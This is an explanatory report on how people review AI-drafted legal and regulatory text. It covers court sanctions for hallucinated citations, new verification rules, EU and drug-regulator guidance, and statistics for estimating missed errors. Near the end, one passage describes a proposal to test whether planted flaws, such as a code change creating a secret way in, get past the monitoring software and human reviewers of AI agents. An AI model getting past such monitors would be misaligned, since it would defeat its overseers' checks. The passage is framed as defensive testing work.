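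The printed cases come closest to checking against sources, because they give the judge the originals, and nobody can print a case that does not exist. An early draft would also be easier to recognise if it had no attachments. But a clerk can attach a case without reading the relevant page. Neither letter describes a check on the choice of file to publish, which is the step that failed. Recording the version number next to the approval would address that failure more directly.

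Sometimes nobody reviews the draft before it takes effect. In August 2025, a trial judge in Vijayawada, India, relied on four nonexistent Supreme Court judgments in a property dispute. According to The Indian Express' *AI ‘hallucination’ again in a court order, SC talks of ‘institutional concern’* (2026), this emerged in January 2026, after a challenge to her order in a higher court. She said that she had used an AI tool for the first time, believed its answers and not looked them up in a legal database.

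The same article describes a failure in a tax authority, which added more than 220 million rupees to a company's income based on three rulings that did not exist. The company had to go to court, where the Bombay High Court cancelled the assessment. A search for the three case names could have prevented the error.

### Corrections that nobody checked

In some failed reviews, someone found a few errors but nobody went on to check for others. *AI in the courts* (Ehrlich, 2025) describes two law firms working on the same brief. A lawyer at one firm sent the other an outline containing invented citations, and the second firm built the material into the brief without anyone at either firm checking them. A special master, whom the court had appointed to handle part of the case, could not find two of the cited cases and asked about them by email. The lawyers removed those two the same day and refiled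 the brief with the other false citations still in it. An associate thanked the special master and confirmed that the citations had been "addressed and updated". The two errors were a reason to check every citation in the brief, but the firm treated them as a complete list.

The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found invented quotations in a draft that a lawyer had written with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that either did not appear in the decisions cited or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. The obvious remedy would have been to have the clerk check the corrected draft, since the clerk already knew what was wrong with the first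 version.

Sethi's replacement citations had the same fault, although people chose them. He replaced the invented "Eduardo v. Garland" with a real case that had a similar name, *Udo v. Garland*. The brief had cited the invented case to show that reports on a country's conditions can support an asylum seeker's fear of persecution. *Udo* mentions such reports only once, to say that those in an earlier case had little value as evidence. The Ninth Circuit inferred that Sethi and Rounds had picked the closest names they could find to hide where the errors came from. Someone other than the person who has to explain the mistake should therefore check the correction.

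### Certificates without sources

A signed statement that every citation is correct does not show that anyone has checked them. *Lawyers' Bar Journal Article Discussing Their AI Hallucination Errors* is about lawyers who had certified to a court that they had verified every statement and citation in their documents, but had not caught the false ones.

A list meant to show that citations have been checked can itself contain invented material. Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who keeps a database of court decisions about such material, records an Indiana case from November 2025 in which a man without a lawyer had cited a nonexistent decision. The court allowed him to file a "Case Law Verification Index", which contained further inventions.

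In *Gregoire v. BART* (2026), a case in the Northern District of California, the judge ordered the lawyer to list each statement that cited a legal authority, word for word and by page and line. The lawyer also had to explain where each statement came from and describe the steps she had taken to verify the filing. This is close to the element-level record in the drug-trial example, except that the lawyer had to reconstruct it after the errors were found. A firm that keeps such a record during the review can use it to answer a judge's questions and can spot gaps in it before the document goes out.

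### Training the people who will review

The defendant won *Hill v. Foundation Media*, a copyright case in New York, but the judge suspected that some quotations and a citation in its lawyers' brief were unchecked AI output. Duane Morris' *AI Drafting And Junior Lawyer Training* (2026), a law firm's account of the case, says that Judge Arun Subramanian demanded an explanation from lead counsel on 24 September 2026. Five days later he decided not to punish anyone, but he called the episode a "wakeup call" and told lead counsel to confirm, when using AI, that every citation, quotation and legal proposition had been double-checked.

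He also warned that, over time, young lawyers who rely too much on AI may not develop properly, and that clients who insist on AI-written briefs to save money may suffer for it. He suggested that firms consider having people write the first draft. Duane Morris explains that lawyers learn to notice an overstated holding or a missing authority by doing research themselves, so a firm that gives this work to a model also loses a way to train its future reviewers. Some newcomers may already lack this training. A judge quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* warned that court interns now come from a generation that learned to write with generative AI.

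The concern is plausible, but the cases only partly support it. The Sethi firm's writers were recent graduates and the CorMedix researcher was a student, but their job was to draft, and the people who should have caught the errors had more experience. Hersh was her firm's managing attorney, and the Ninth Circuit assumed that Sethi was the managing attorney of his. Neither needed better judgement to discover that a quotation was missing from a decision; they only needed to open the decision.

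Training matters more when a brief slightly overstates a holding or omits a contrary case. Such errors seldom lead to an order about AI, partly because, as the Ninth Circuit points out, some are hard to tell from poor legal reasoning. Court orders would therefore be poor evidence of the decline that Subramanian fears, even if it were well under way. His suggestion also has a more immediate advantage, because a lawyer who writes first cannot be anchored by the model's draft. But writing first takes up much of the time that the model was supposed to save.

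### How many cases there are, and which ones come to light

Charlotin has collected court decisions since April 2023. His total stood at 1,600 from 35 countries between mid-May and mid-June 2026, according to The Straits Times, including 1,116 from the United States, 173 from Canada, 74 from Australia and 59 from Britain. He generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, with some exceptions at his discretion. Other people send him cases, so the list depends partly on who is looking for them. He also offers an automated citation checker based on the database.

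The total is a poor guide to professional review. Of 50 entries dated 4 to 17 November 2025, about three-fifths concern people who represented themselves and probably had nobody else to check their work. Nearly all the rest concern lawyers. Elrod counted only lawyers in the United States and found 239 cases in the same database by 18 February 2026.

The figures also don't give an error rate, which would require knowing how many filings people had written with AI, including those with no errors and those whose errors nobody noticed. A rising total could mean that lawyers have become more careless, more people are using AI, judges have become more suspicious, or more people are contributing to the database.

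The database is also a selected sample of the kinds of error. In 39 of the 50 entries, the court found at least one wholly invented item, usually a case. Invented cases may be that common, but they are also the easiest errors to prove. The Ninth Circuit warned that lawyers and judges are more likely to overlook a real case that does not support the claim. Courts also cannot count on the opposing side to find the errors. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California court fined a lawyer $10,000 for invented citations but refused to award the other side its legal fees because, the ABA Journal reports, that side had apparently not noticed the invented citations until the court did. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, described in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, both sides filed invented citations, and the judge removed all four lawyers from the case.

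It is even harder to learn from court orders whether the new procedures work. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quoted the New York lawyer Steven Feldman on his "database reconciliation procedures", which included consulting original legal sources when something did not match. According to Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026), by February 2026 his judge had found that he had filed false citations on three occasions, and she entered judgment against his client without a trial. His procedures may have been inadequate, or he may not have followed them.

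Failures like his are overrepresented, because judges have no reason to write about a firm whose new procedure works. But the absence of a second scandal is weak evidence of success, since errors may have become harder to see rather than rarer. Wingate wrote his letter three months after the faulty order and gave no figures on the errors that the second clerk or the printed cases had helped catch by then.

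## What courts and regulators require of the reviewer

Judges can require a firm to adopt a new review procedure, but they rarely learn whether it works. Since 2023, courts in the United States have proposed or adopted rules on checking filings, which differ mostly in how much the reviewer must check. Some require the reviewer only to confirm that cited cases exist. Others also require checking that quotations are accurate, or that each case supports the sentence that cites it. Medicines regulators have written much less about checking text, and most of what they have written is not binding.

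### The Tenth Circuit's four checks

The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, posted the fullest list on 20 November 2026, in an amended Rule 46.5 that takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026), a law firm's account of the rule, anyone who signs a filing will certify by doing so that a human has independently verified four things:

- the cited authorities exist;
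- the quotations and citations are accurate;
- each authority supports the proposition for which the filer cites it;
- the paper complies with the relevant rules and ethical obligations.

The first check catches invented cases, and the second catches altered quotations. The third would have caught the Sethi firm's citation of *Singh v. Gonzales*, a real decision on a different subject. Only the third check requires someone to read the decision rather than just find it.

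Omissions get less attention. A brief that leaves out a contrary case can pass the first three checks. The fourth helps a little, because US rules of professional conduct require lawyers to disclose controlling precedent directly against their client if the other side has not. But that duty covers only precedent the lawyer knows about, so it does not help when the model left out the case and nobody looked for it.

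The court had published a narrower version on 18 September, covering only "any document prepared with the assistance of generative artificial intelligence", and invited comments for a month. The adopted rule covers every filing, and its last sentence gives the certification the same force whether or not AI was used in drafting. Press accounts disagree about the rule's scope. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) describes a rule for filings that use AI, while Keckley (2026) describes human review for all submissions. The text that Baker Botts quotes supports Keckley.

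The change closes a gap, because the person who signs a brief may not know how a colleague or an outside writer produced it. Sethi's firm, which said it banned generative AI, could have argued that the September version did not apply to its briefs. A commentator in The National Law Review had also asked whether using AI only to correct grammar would trigger the duty under the proposal, a question that no longer matters under the wider rule.

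The third check also changed. In September it would have required the reviewer to verify the accuracy of the "legal analysis", and the same commentator pointed out that lawyers can reasonably disagree about what a case means. The revised check is whether an authority supports a particular proposition. Lawyers can also dispute that, but the question is narrower, and a reviewer can answer it by pointing to a passage.

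The rule does not require the signer to do the checking personally. A supervisor can rely on a junior's work, as Sethi and Rounds did, and sign in good faith without opening any of the cases. Unlike an element-level record, a certificate also does not show which passages anyone read.

### Existence, accuracy and support

Since 15 June 2026, Florida's Rule 2.515(d)(2) has made everyone who signs a court filing represent that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". According to The National Law Review's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue* (2026), the rule applies to lawyers and to people representing themselves, and nobody has to disclose whether they used AI. The Florida Supreme Court wanted one statewide rule to replace local courts' various orders. "Accurately cited" clearly covers the case name and reference, and probably quotations. It is less clear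 that citing a correctly quoted case on the wrong subject would breach the rule.

New York's Part 161, in force since 1 June 2026, applies only to people who use AI, who must review the court paper carefully and make sure it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Mondaq describes this as a clarification of existing duties. Individual courts may also adopt a model rule under which the signature certifies that the paper contains no such fabrications, and judges may impose their own requirements. A bill pending in the state senate, S2698, would also require lawyers to disclose their use of generative AI and certify that a human had verified the content.

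The Texas Supreme Court has given preliminary approval to amendments under which anyone who signs a filing would vouch that it contains no invented citations, quotations or holdings. Baker Botts points out that this does not cover whether an authority supports the proposition it is cited for, so a real holding stretched to fit the argument might not break the rule. The court expected the amendments to take effect on 1 October 2026, but had issued no final order by 1 December.

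| Rule | Status, 1 December 2026 | Existence | Accuracy | Support | Who signs | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth Circuit, Rule 46.5 | Adopted; in force 1 January 2027 | Yes | Yes, quotations and citations | Yes | Lawyer or self-represented party | Issue waived, filing struck, appeal dismissed or judgment affirmed, monetary sanctions |
| Florida, Rule 2.515 | In force | Yes | Yes, "accurately cited" | Not mentioned | Lawyer or self-represented party | Reprimand, contempt, filing struck, case dismissed, costs and fees |
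| New York, Part 161 | In force, for papers prepared with AI | Yes | Only as a ban on fabricated material | Not mentioned | Lawyer or party; the signature certifies this only in courts that adopt the model rule | Existing sanctions, fees and professional discipline |
| Texas, proposal | Preliminary approval | Yes | Only as a ban on fabricated quotations | Only as a ban on fabricated holdings | Everyone who signs a filing | Existing sanctions for improper filings |
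| Fifth Circuit | Declined to adopt an AI rule, June 2024 | Existing duty | Existing duty | Existing duty | Lawyer or party, with no AI certificate | Fines, suspension, disbarment |

The support column matters more as models improve at finding real sources. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes how researchers in Switzerland and Germany tested this with a set of questions called HalluHard. On research questions, giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 access to web search cut its rate of reference errors from 38.6% to 7%. Its rate of content errors, where the source does not support the claim, fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. With search, content errors were about four times as common as reference errors, so a reviewer who only confirmed that each source existed would have missed most of the errors. These questions were not about law, and newer models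 may have lower rates of both kinds of error.

### Courts with no rule, and judges with stricter ones

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, was the first federal appeals court to consider a certificate on AI use. Under its November 2023 proposal, filers would certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had reviewed the generated text, including its citations and legal analysis. The court dropped the plan in June 2024, after lawyers objected that the existing rules were enough. In its notice, the court warned that "'I used AI' will not be an excuse for an otherwise sanctionable offense."

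That notice itself cited the wrong rule. It reminded lawyers of their duties under Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 6(b)(1)(B), which concerns notices of appeal in some bankruptcy cases. The court evidently meant Rule 46(b)(1)(B), on the discipline of lawyers. The National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* credits Utsav Gupta, a master's student, with finding the error more than two years after the notice was published. By then the law firm King & Spalding had included the bankruptcy provision in its own analysis. The court has since corrected the notice. There is no evidence that AI caused the error, but a reviewer who checked only whether the cited rule existed would have approved the citation.

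Other courts also rely on general duties. A Baker Botts update reports that the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, plans no AI-specific orders, but one of its judges has told lawyers to expect sanctions if they cite nonexistent cases. The Sixth Circuit used its ordinary powers to punish lawyers for fake citations, according to Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*, apparently without knowing whether the lawyers had used AI.

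Some judges demand more than any of the statewide rules. Judge Nina Wang's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, requires every filing to include a certificate stating whether generative AI was used. Everyone who contributed to the drafting must sign it, including the junior who wrote a paragraph as well as the partner who signs the filing. If AI was used, each of them must certify that the filer or another human personally reviewed the AI's language for accuracy, "even if later edited by a human". For citations, they must certify only that the authorities are real.

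A litigant challenged the order as compelled speech, and Wang rejected the argument in April 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) supports her ruling, noting that courts routinely require filers to certify things like word counts.

In a Kansas federal court, *Standing Order 26-01 Use of AI* (Broomes, 2026) lets judges who see a reason to do so require a party to certify under oath which portions of a filing AI generated, which tool was used, and that the filer personally verified each authority. The certificate adds no burden for careful filers, but judges usually require it after something has gone wrong. Connecticut's state judges require filers to verify evidence produced by generative AI as well as citations and authorities, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

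### Whether a signature adds any checking

Critics of certification argue that lawyers already have to do all this, and the Tenth Circuit's decisions support this argument. In *Moore v. City of Del City*, the Tenth Circuit (2025) upheld the lower court's judgment and, as an alternative, dismissed the appeal as a sanction for misusing generative AI. In February 2026 it ordered a lawyer named Amarsingh to pay $1,000 towards her opponent's legal costs. Judge Hartz wrote that she had failed in a "fundamental duty" to confirm that the cited cases exist and stand for the propositions cited, and to quote them accurately (Colorado Politics, 2026). The court gave all lawyers practising before it much the same warning in a case a month later (Colorado Politics, *10th Circuit warns lawyers after finding fake case in filing*, 2026).

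That court therefore already required three of the four checks and had already used dismissal as a penalty. The only sanctions the September proposal added were treating an issue as waived and striking a document. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, concludes that lawyers need to follow existing rules. Another objection is that lawyers have already signed such certificates for documents that contained false citations.

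Supporters accept that the duties are old. The court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, told Reuters that lawyers must already check their filings but that the court keeps finding unchecked AI-generated material, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). The commentator in The National Law Review welcomed the September proposal because it turned those duties into specific checks that filers can build into their work before they submit a document. Checking whether an authority supports the argument can also expose errors that a filer would miss by asking the chatbot to confirm its own answer. The commentator concedes that the effect of such instructions "remains unproven".

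How much a list helps depends on why people file unchecked text. Someone who does not realise that a chatbot can attach a false holding to a real case may learn this from the rule. Amarsingh told the court that she had assumed ChatGPT's output was accurate and had not compared the quotations with the cases. A list could help someone in that position, and it could help people without a lawyer even more, since they may never have heard of the general duty. It is less likely to help someone who knows they should check the text but doesn't, or who assumes that a colleague has checked it.

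A certificate also helps judges punish errors after they are found. Florida's court wrote its rule partly to remove doubt about judges' power to punish inaccurate filings, and it is easier to prove that a specific certificate is false than that a filer failed to inquire reasonably. This may deter some filers, but it may also punish clients for their lawyers' mistakes, because the client suffers when an issue is waived. For this reason, the National Law Review commentator, who supports the rule, wants judges to be more lenient about isolated errors that the filer corrects promptly.

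Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these rules reduces errors. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, observes that fake citations have persisted despite standing orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Rodriguez (2026), a professor of legal writing, describes an alarming rise in fictitious AI output since *Mata v. Avianca*, the first federal case on the problem, where the judge sanctioned the lawyers. Orders and sanctions have not ended the problem, but they may have limited it, since the use of AI grew over the same years.

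About five months after Judge Wang upheld her certification order, she struck objections by Antonio Miller, a self-represented litigant. According to Greenberg Traurig's *When The Robot Lies* (2026), some of his citations named the wrong court, and others identified a real case correctly but misdescribed it, in one instance reporting the opposite outcome. The example is discouraging, but one litigant's errors are weak evidence of how the order affects everyone else.

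The number of cases may have started to fall. Henderson reports that Charlotin has found fewer worldwide in 2026, which he attributes to greater awareness and better models. The Tenth Circuit's rule cannot have contributed, since it is not yet in force, and the New York and Florida rules date only from June. Counts of court decisions would be a poor test of the rules anyway, since they also depend on how hard judges look for errors.

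Because the rules take effect on different dates, researchers could run a better study. They could draw random filings from New York, Florida and a state without a rule, from before and after June 2026, and check every citation whether or not a judge had complained. They would have to read the cited cases, not just look them up, or they would miss the same errors that the narrower rules miss.

### The EU AI Act

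Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Few laws mention this bias, but Article 14 does not prescribe a remedy, such as comparing the output with its source. A maker could presumably partly meet this requirement with training and an on-screen warning.

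The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. National or EU law can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, allow the person operating the system to be one of the two. The two-person check is close to an independent second reading, but the Act does not expressly require that the first person's verdict be hidden from the second.

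Neither duty covers most of the documents that lawyers and drug companies write. High-risk systems are those for certain listed uses or built into certain regulated products, including some medical devices. The list includes tools that help judges research and interpret the law, but not tools that help lawyers write briefs. The duties for listed uses were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027, and moved the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

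Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, anyone who uses AI to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI was used, unless a human has reviewed the text and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. The Article does not define review, so it is unclear whether one quick reading is enough.

### Medicines and regulatory submissions

US rules on electronic signatures, in force since 1997, require each signature to include the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, as in the record for patient 1047. Companies must also link signatures to their records so that nobody can copy one onto another document, and have written policies that hold people accountable for what they sign. A reviewer who signs several times in one session must give full credentials the first time, usually a user name and password, and at least one of them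 each time after that. If each verdict were a formal signature, Moreau would have to enter her password for every element. Logging the verdicts individually and signing the finished record is more practical. The rules do not specify which documents the signer must have compared.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance in January 2025 on AI that supports decisions about drugs. Under the draft, a company would gather evidence about a model in proportion to how much a decision depends on it and how serious a wrong decision would be. The draft does not cover AI used to write regulatory submissions, as long as this use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. Using AI to write a safety narrative may not meet that condition, because a wrong dose in the narrative could distort the regulator's view of the drug's safety. FDA guidance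 consists of recommendations, even when final.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) addresses machine-written text more directly. In its reflection paper on AI, adopted in September 2024, the agency expects close human supervision when companies use AI to draft, edit or translate product information, such as the leaflet in a box of tablets. It warns that language models can produce plausible but wrong or incomplete text, and expects companies to have a quality review that ensures all of the text is factually correct before they submit it. The warning about incomplete text goes further than the court rules, which hardly address omissions. The paper is not binding and leaves the method to the company. In January 2026 the two agencies jointly published ten principles for AI in drug development, which are even more general.

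The most detailed treatment of the reviewer is in the draft of Annex 22, a proposed addition to the European Commission's rules on good manufacturing practice for drugs. The Commission opened a consultation on the draft in July 2025 and accepted comments until 7 October. The draft would bar language models from critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In other manufacturing tasks, qualified staff would be responsible for ensuring that the output is fit for its purpose.

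The draft also covers manufacturers that test a model less thoroughly because a person will review its output. Such a manufacturer would have to keep records of the human review and, depending on the risk, might have to review every output. It would also have to monitor the reviewers' training and the consistency of their performance, as it would for any other manual task. To do this, it would need some way to find out how many errors its reviewers miss, which none of the court rules require of a law firm.

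## Calculating how many errors a review lets through

A drug manufacturer that has to monitor its reviewers needs to know how many errors they miss. It can calculate this number, which the finished documents don't show, from the number of errors in the drafts and the share that reviewers catch.

Suppose a model writes 200 documents of 40 elements each. If 1% of the 8,000 elements are wrong, the documents contain 80 errors. That 1% rate is somewhat below the one Asgari and colleagues found in consultation notes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes such rates as low enough for single errors to escape attention, but high enough for errors to accumulate with heavy use.

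### One reader or two

Suppose a reader catches 60% of 80 errors, leaving 32. If a second reader also catches 60%, independently of the first, 40% of those 32 remain, or 12.8 on average over many such batches. In general, the number of errors left is the number present multiplied by each reader's miss rate.

The 60% is also invented, and it may be too high. Software inspections, in which programmers read code or design documents for defects, find 57% of them on average, according to a literature review cited in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999). In a study that Fox and colleagues describe, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in machine-drafted messages to patients. If each reader caught 30%, one reader would leave 56 errors and two would leave 39.2.

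The number of faulty documents matters as well, because one false citation can be enough for a sanction. If the 80 errors fall at random, about 66 of the 200 documents contain at least one. One reader who catches 60% of errors reduces this to about 30 documents, and a second such reader reduces it to about 12.

### Errors that neither reader can see

These figures assume that every error is equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that both readers miss the same 20 of the 80 errors, perhaps because these are omissions and neither reader listed the facts in the source first. Each reader catches 80% of the other 60.

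| Invented example, 80 errors | All equally visible | 20 invisible to both readers |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by one reader | 48 | 48 |
| Left after one reader | 32 | 32 |
| Left after two readers | 12.8 | 22.4 |
| Left after three readers | 5.1 | 20.5 |

A single reader catches 48 errors either way, so testing one reader's overall detection rate would not reveal the problem. It appears with the second reader, who catches only 9.6 of the remaining 32 errors because 20 of them are invisible. If all errors were equally visible, the second reader would catch twice as many. The 20 invisible errors remain however many similar readers the team adds.

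The blind spot also makes the second reading less efficient. If each reader wrongly flags 1% of the correct elements, the second reader adds about 78 new false alarms. That is four for each additional error caught if all errors are equally visible, and eight if 20 are invisible.

This also happens when some errors are hard to find but not invisible. If two readers find the same errors hard, the share that both miss is (1 − *m*)² + *v*, where *m* is the average detection rate and *v* is the variance of the rate from one error to another. With 20 invisible errors, *m* is 0.6 and *v* is 0.12, so both miss 28% of the errors instead of 16%.

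Researchers have found shared failures even where they had reason to expect independent ones. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests of each version, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for any program. The paper also cites evidence from mammography that the tumours radiologists find difficult are difficult for AI too.

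AI reviewers also tend to miss the same errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to language models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best of the 11 systems he reported on caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. Based on their individual scores, about 0.015 errors would be expected to escape all 11 systems if they missed errors independently. In fact, seven escaped, all of them omissions. Another language model did the scoring, with only spot checks by hand, so the exact counts are uncertain.

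Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to measure such overlap before they use a model as a second opinion on diagnoses. Doctors and the model would judge the same cases separately, and the hospital would count how often both were wrong. In the paper's hypothetical example, doctors err in 9.5% of 1,000 cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075). In the example, both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice that rate, so the hospital could not treat the model as an independent check.

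Measuring the overlap takes many cases because shared errors are rare. The paper suggests rejecting a model if the overlap exceeds 1.2 times the figure expected under independence. The uncertainty is so large that a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases and 60% with 20,000. Few organisations could have experts judge 20,000 cases. The paper is a proposal, and its authors know of no hospital that has published such counts for its own cases.

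Independence is also easy to lose. In a trial that the paper cites, a model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of 58 sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first. Hiding the first reader's verdicts therefore matters even when the second reader is a program.

A second reader may catch more errors by using a different method than by repeating the first reader's. Suppose the second reader ignores the draft's statements and works only from a list of facts in the source. This reader catches 16 of the 20 invisible omissions but none of the 12 remaining errors of other kinds. That leaves 16 errors, compared with 22.4 after two ordinary readings.

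### Estimating the total from the overlap

Two readers' findings can also provide an estimate of how many errors the text originally contained. The method, *capture-recapture*, comes from biology. Researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second sample. If many animals in the second sample are marked, the population is probably small.

With errors, suppose readers A and B each find 48, including 28.8 that both find. B has therefore found 60% of A's errors. If A's errors are a fair sample, B has found 60% of all errors, and 48 is 60% of 80. The formula is:

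> estimated total = errors found by A × errors found by B ÷ errors found by both

This gives the right answer when all errors are equally visible. When 20 are invisible, A and B still find 48 each, but the overlap is 38.4, because each catches 80% of the 60 visible errors. The estimate is 48 × 48 ÷ 38.4, or 60. It is too low because the errors A found were not a fair sample, since they could not include any invisible ones. Together the readers have found 57.6 errors, so the team would think 2.4 were left when there were 22.4.

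Software engineers have used the method since 1992, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, mainly to decide whether to inspect a document again. A team sets a minimum share of defects that an inspection should find, divides the number found by the estimated total, and orders another inspection if the result is below the minimum. A wrong estimate can still lead to the right decision. In an example from El-Emam and Laitenberger, an inspection finds 20 of 30 defects, or 67%. A team that estimated the total at 24 would calculate 83%, but both figures are above a minimum of 57%, so it would correctly decide against another inspection.

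The simulation covered 1,000 inspections for each of 48 combinations of reader ability and defect difficulty, always with 30 defects. The best formula for two readers was Chapman's version, which corrects for small samples and allows for readers of different ability. Using it to decide whether to reinspect led to better decisions than never reinspecting, which was the usual practice. But Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that real inspections do not fully meet the method's assumptions, and that it therefore underestimates the remaining faults. They proposed a correction based on past experience.

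The estimate can also be too high. If A concentrates on doses and B on dates, they will find few of the same errors, and the formula will overestimate how many are left. Both readers should therefore check the same elements in the same way, without conferring, and the team should count only confirmed errors. A high estimate of the remaining errors is a good reason to read the batch again, but even with these precautions, a low estimate is weak evidence that the batch is clean.

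### Planting errors

A team that plants errors knows how many there are, including any that no reader finds, so it can measure each reader's detection rate directly. If a quarter of the planted errors are omissions and both readers miss them all, the team learns that its readers tend to miss omissions, which capture-recapture cannot show.

The errors have to be realistic. Litvak's first set was so basic that the models caught nearly everything. He made it harder by deleting text as well as changing it, such as the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure, but he does not know whether his final set resembles the errors in real papers. A company can use its own past errors instead, especially any that a customer or regulator noticed after the reviewers had approved the document. In the drug-trial example, someone could change patient 1047's dose from 10 mg to 20 mg,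 or delete the ibuprofen. A company that tested reviewers only with invented court cases would learn little about whether they notice a real case that does not support the claim.

Planted errors must not reach the final document. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, has the tester establish the right answer independently, save a verified reference copy and then introduce one known change. For document review, it is safest to plant errors only in a copy and keep a list of them hidden from the reviewer. Afterwards, someone transfers the reviewer's corrections of real errors to the original and searches it for every planted error on the list. That person also has to check the original elements that the planted errors replaced, because the reviewer never saw them.

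If reviewers normally work with checking software, the team should sometimes test them without it, because a test that always included the software would miss a decline in their own ability to find errors. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model how such a decline might happen. In their illustration, which uses assumed values, people and a very good automated checker together detect 99.3% of errors, so the organisation stops paying for routine practice. When the checker first fails, detection falls to 21.5%. With a less informative checker, the organisation keeps its staff in practice and still detects 75% of errors when the checker fails.

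*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for AI developers, whose staff review the actions of AI agents. Testers would plant flaws, such as a code change that creates a secret way in, and count how many get past both the monitoring software and the human reviewers. The paper reports that nobody has yet run or published a comparable test of those reviewers.

### What ten planted errors can show

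A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer catches six of ten planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 26% to 88%. A reviewer with a true rate of 26% would catch six or more in about one test in 40, and one with a true rate of 88% would catch six or fewer about as often. In the example with 80 errors, a rate of 26% would leave 59 errors and a rate of 88% about 10. Even if the reviewer catches all ten planted errors, the interval extends down to 69%.

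If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 errors, the interval for the catch rate narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. A team can reach 100 errors sooner by pooling results across reviewers, but this gives only their average rate. Estimating separate rates for omissions, altered details and unsupported claims would take 100 errors of each type.

### Planted images at airports

Airports have far more experience with this method than document reviewers do. Their X-ray machines project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto pictures of passengers' bags. Many countries require this, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). When a screener reports a threat, the machine immediately shows whether it was a planted image. If it was, the screener looks at the bag again without it.

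Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport. Once each screener had seen about 100 images, about 70% of the variation between their scores reflected real differences rather than chance, which is reliable enough for a first indication. Specialists recommend 80% before a score has consequences for an individual, and reaching that level took an average of 214 images per screener.

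The scores also predicted who would do well in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of these items, a lower share than they caught of the planted images, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would catch 90% of real threats. Some planted images are easier to spot because they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found this in about one image in six. They calculated that without images that lined up badly with the rest of the bag, the miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%. A planted error in a document could also be easier to spot, for instance because it uses a different date format.

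The airport planted images in 2.9% of bags. If a company planted one error in 2.9% of its 200 documents, the reviewers would see about six, far too few to measure how many errors they miss. A test with 100 planted errors would need one in every second document.

### Whether planting improves attention

Planted errors might also make reviewers more alert by making errors seem less rare. The airport study does not show whether this happens, because it had no comparison group of screeners who saw no planted images. Laboratory experiments have produced mixed results.

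In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the real screens contained a T. Scattering 50 extra screens with a T among 250 real ones helped students find more of the real Ts, without a noticeable rise in false alarms. But when there were two targets, the students mainly improved on the one that the extra screens showed more often. Planting wrong dates might therefore make reviewers better at noticing wrong dates without helping them notice omissions.

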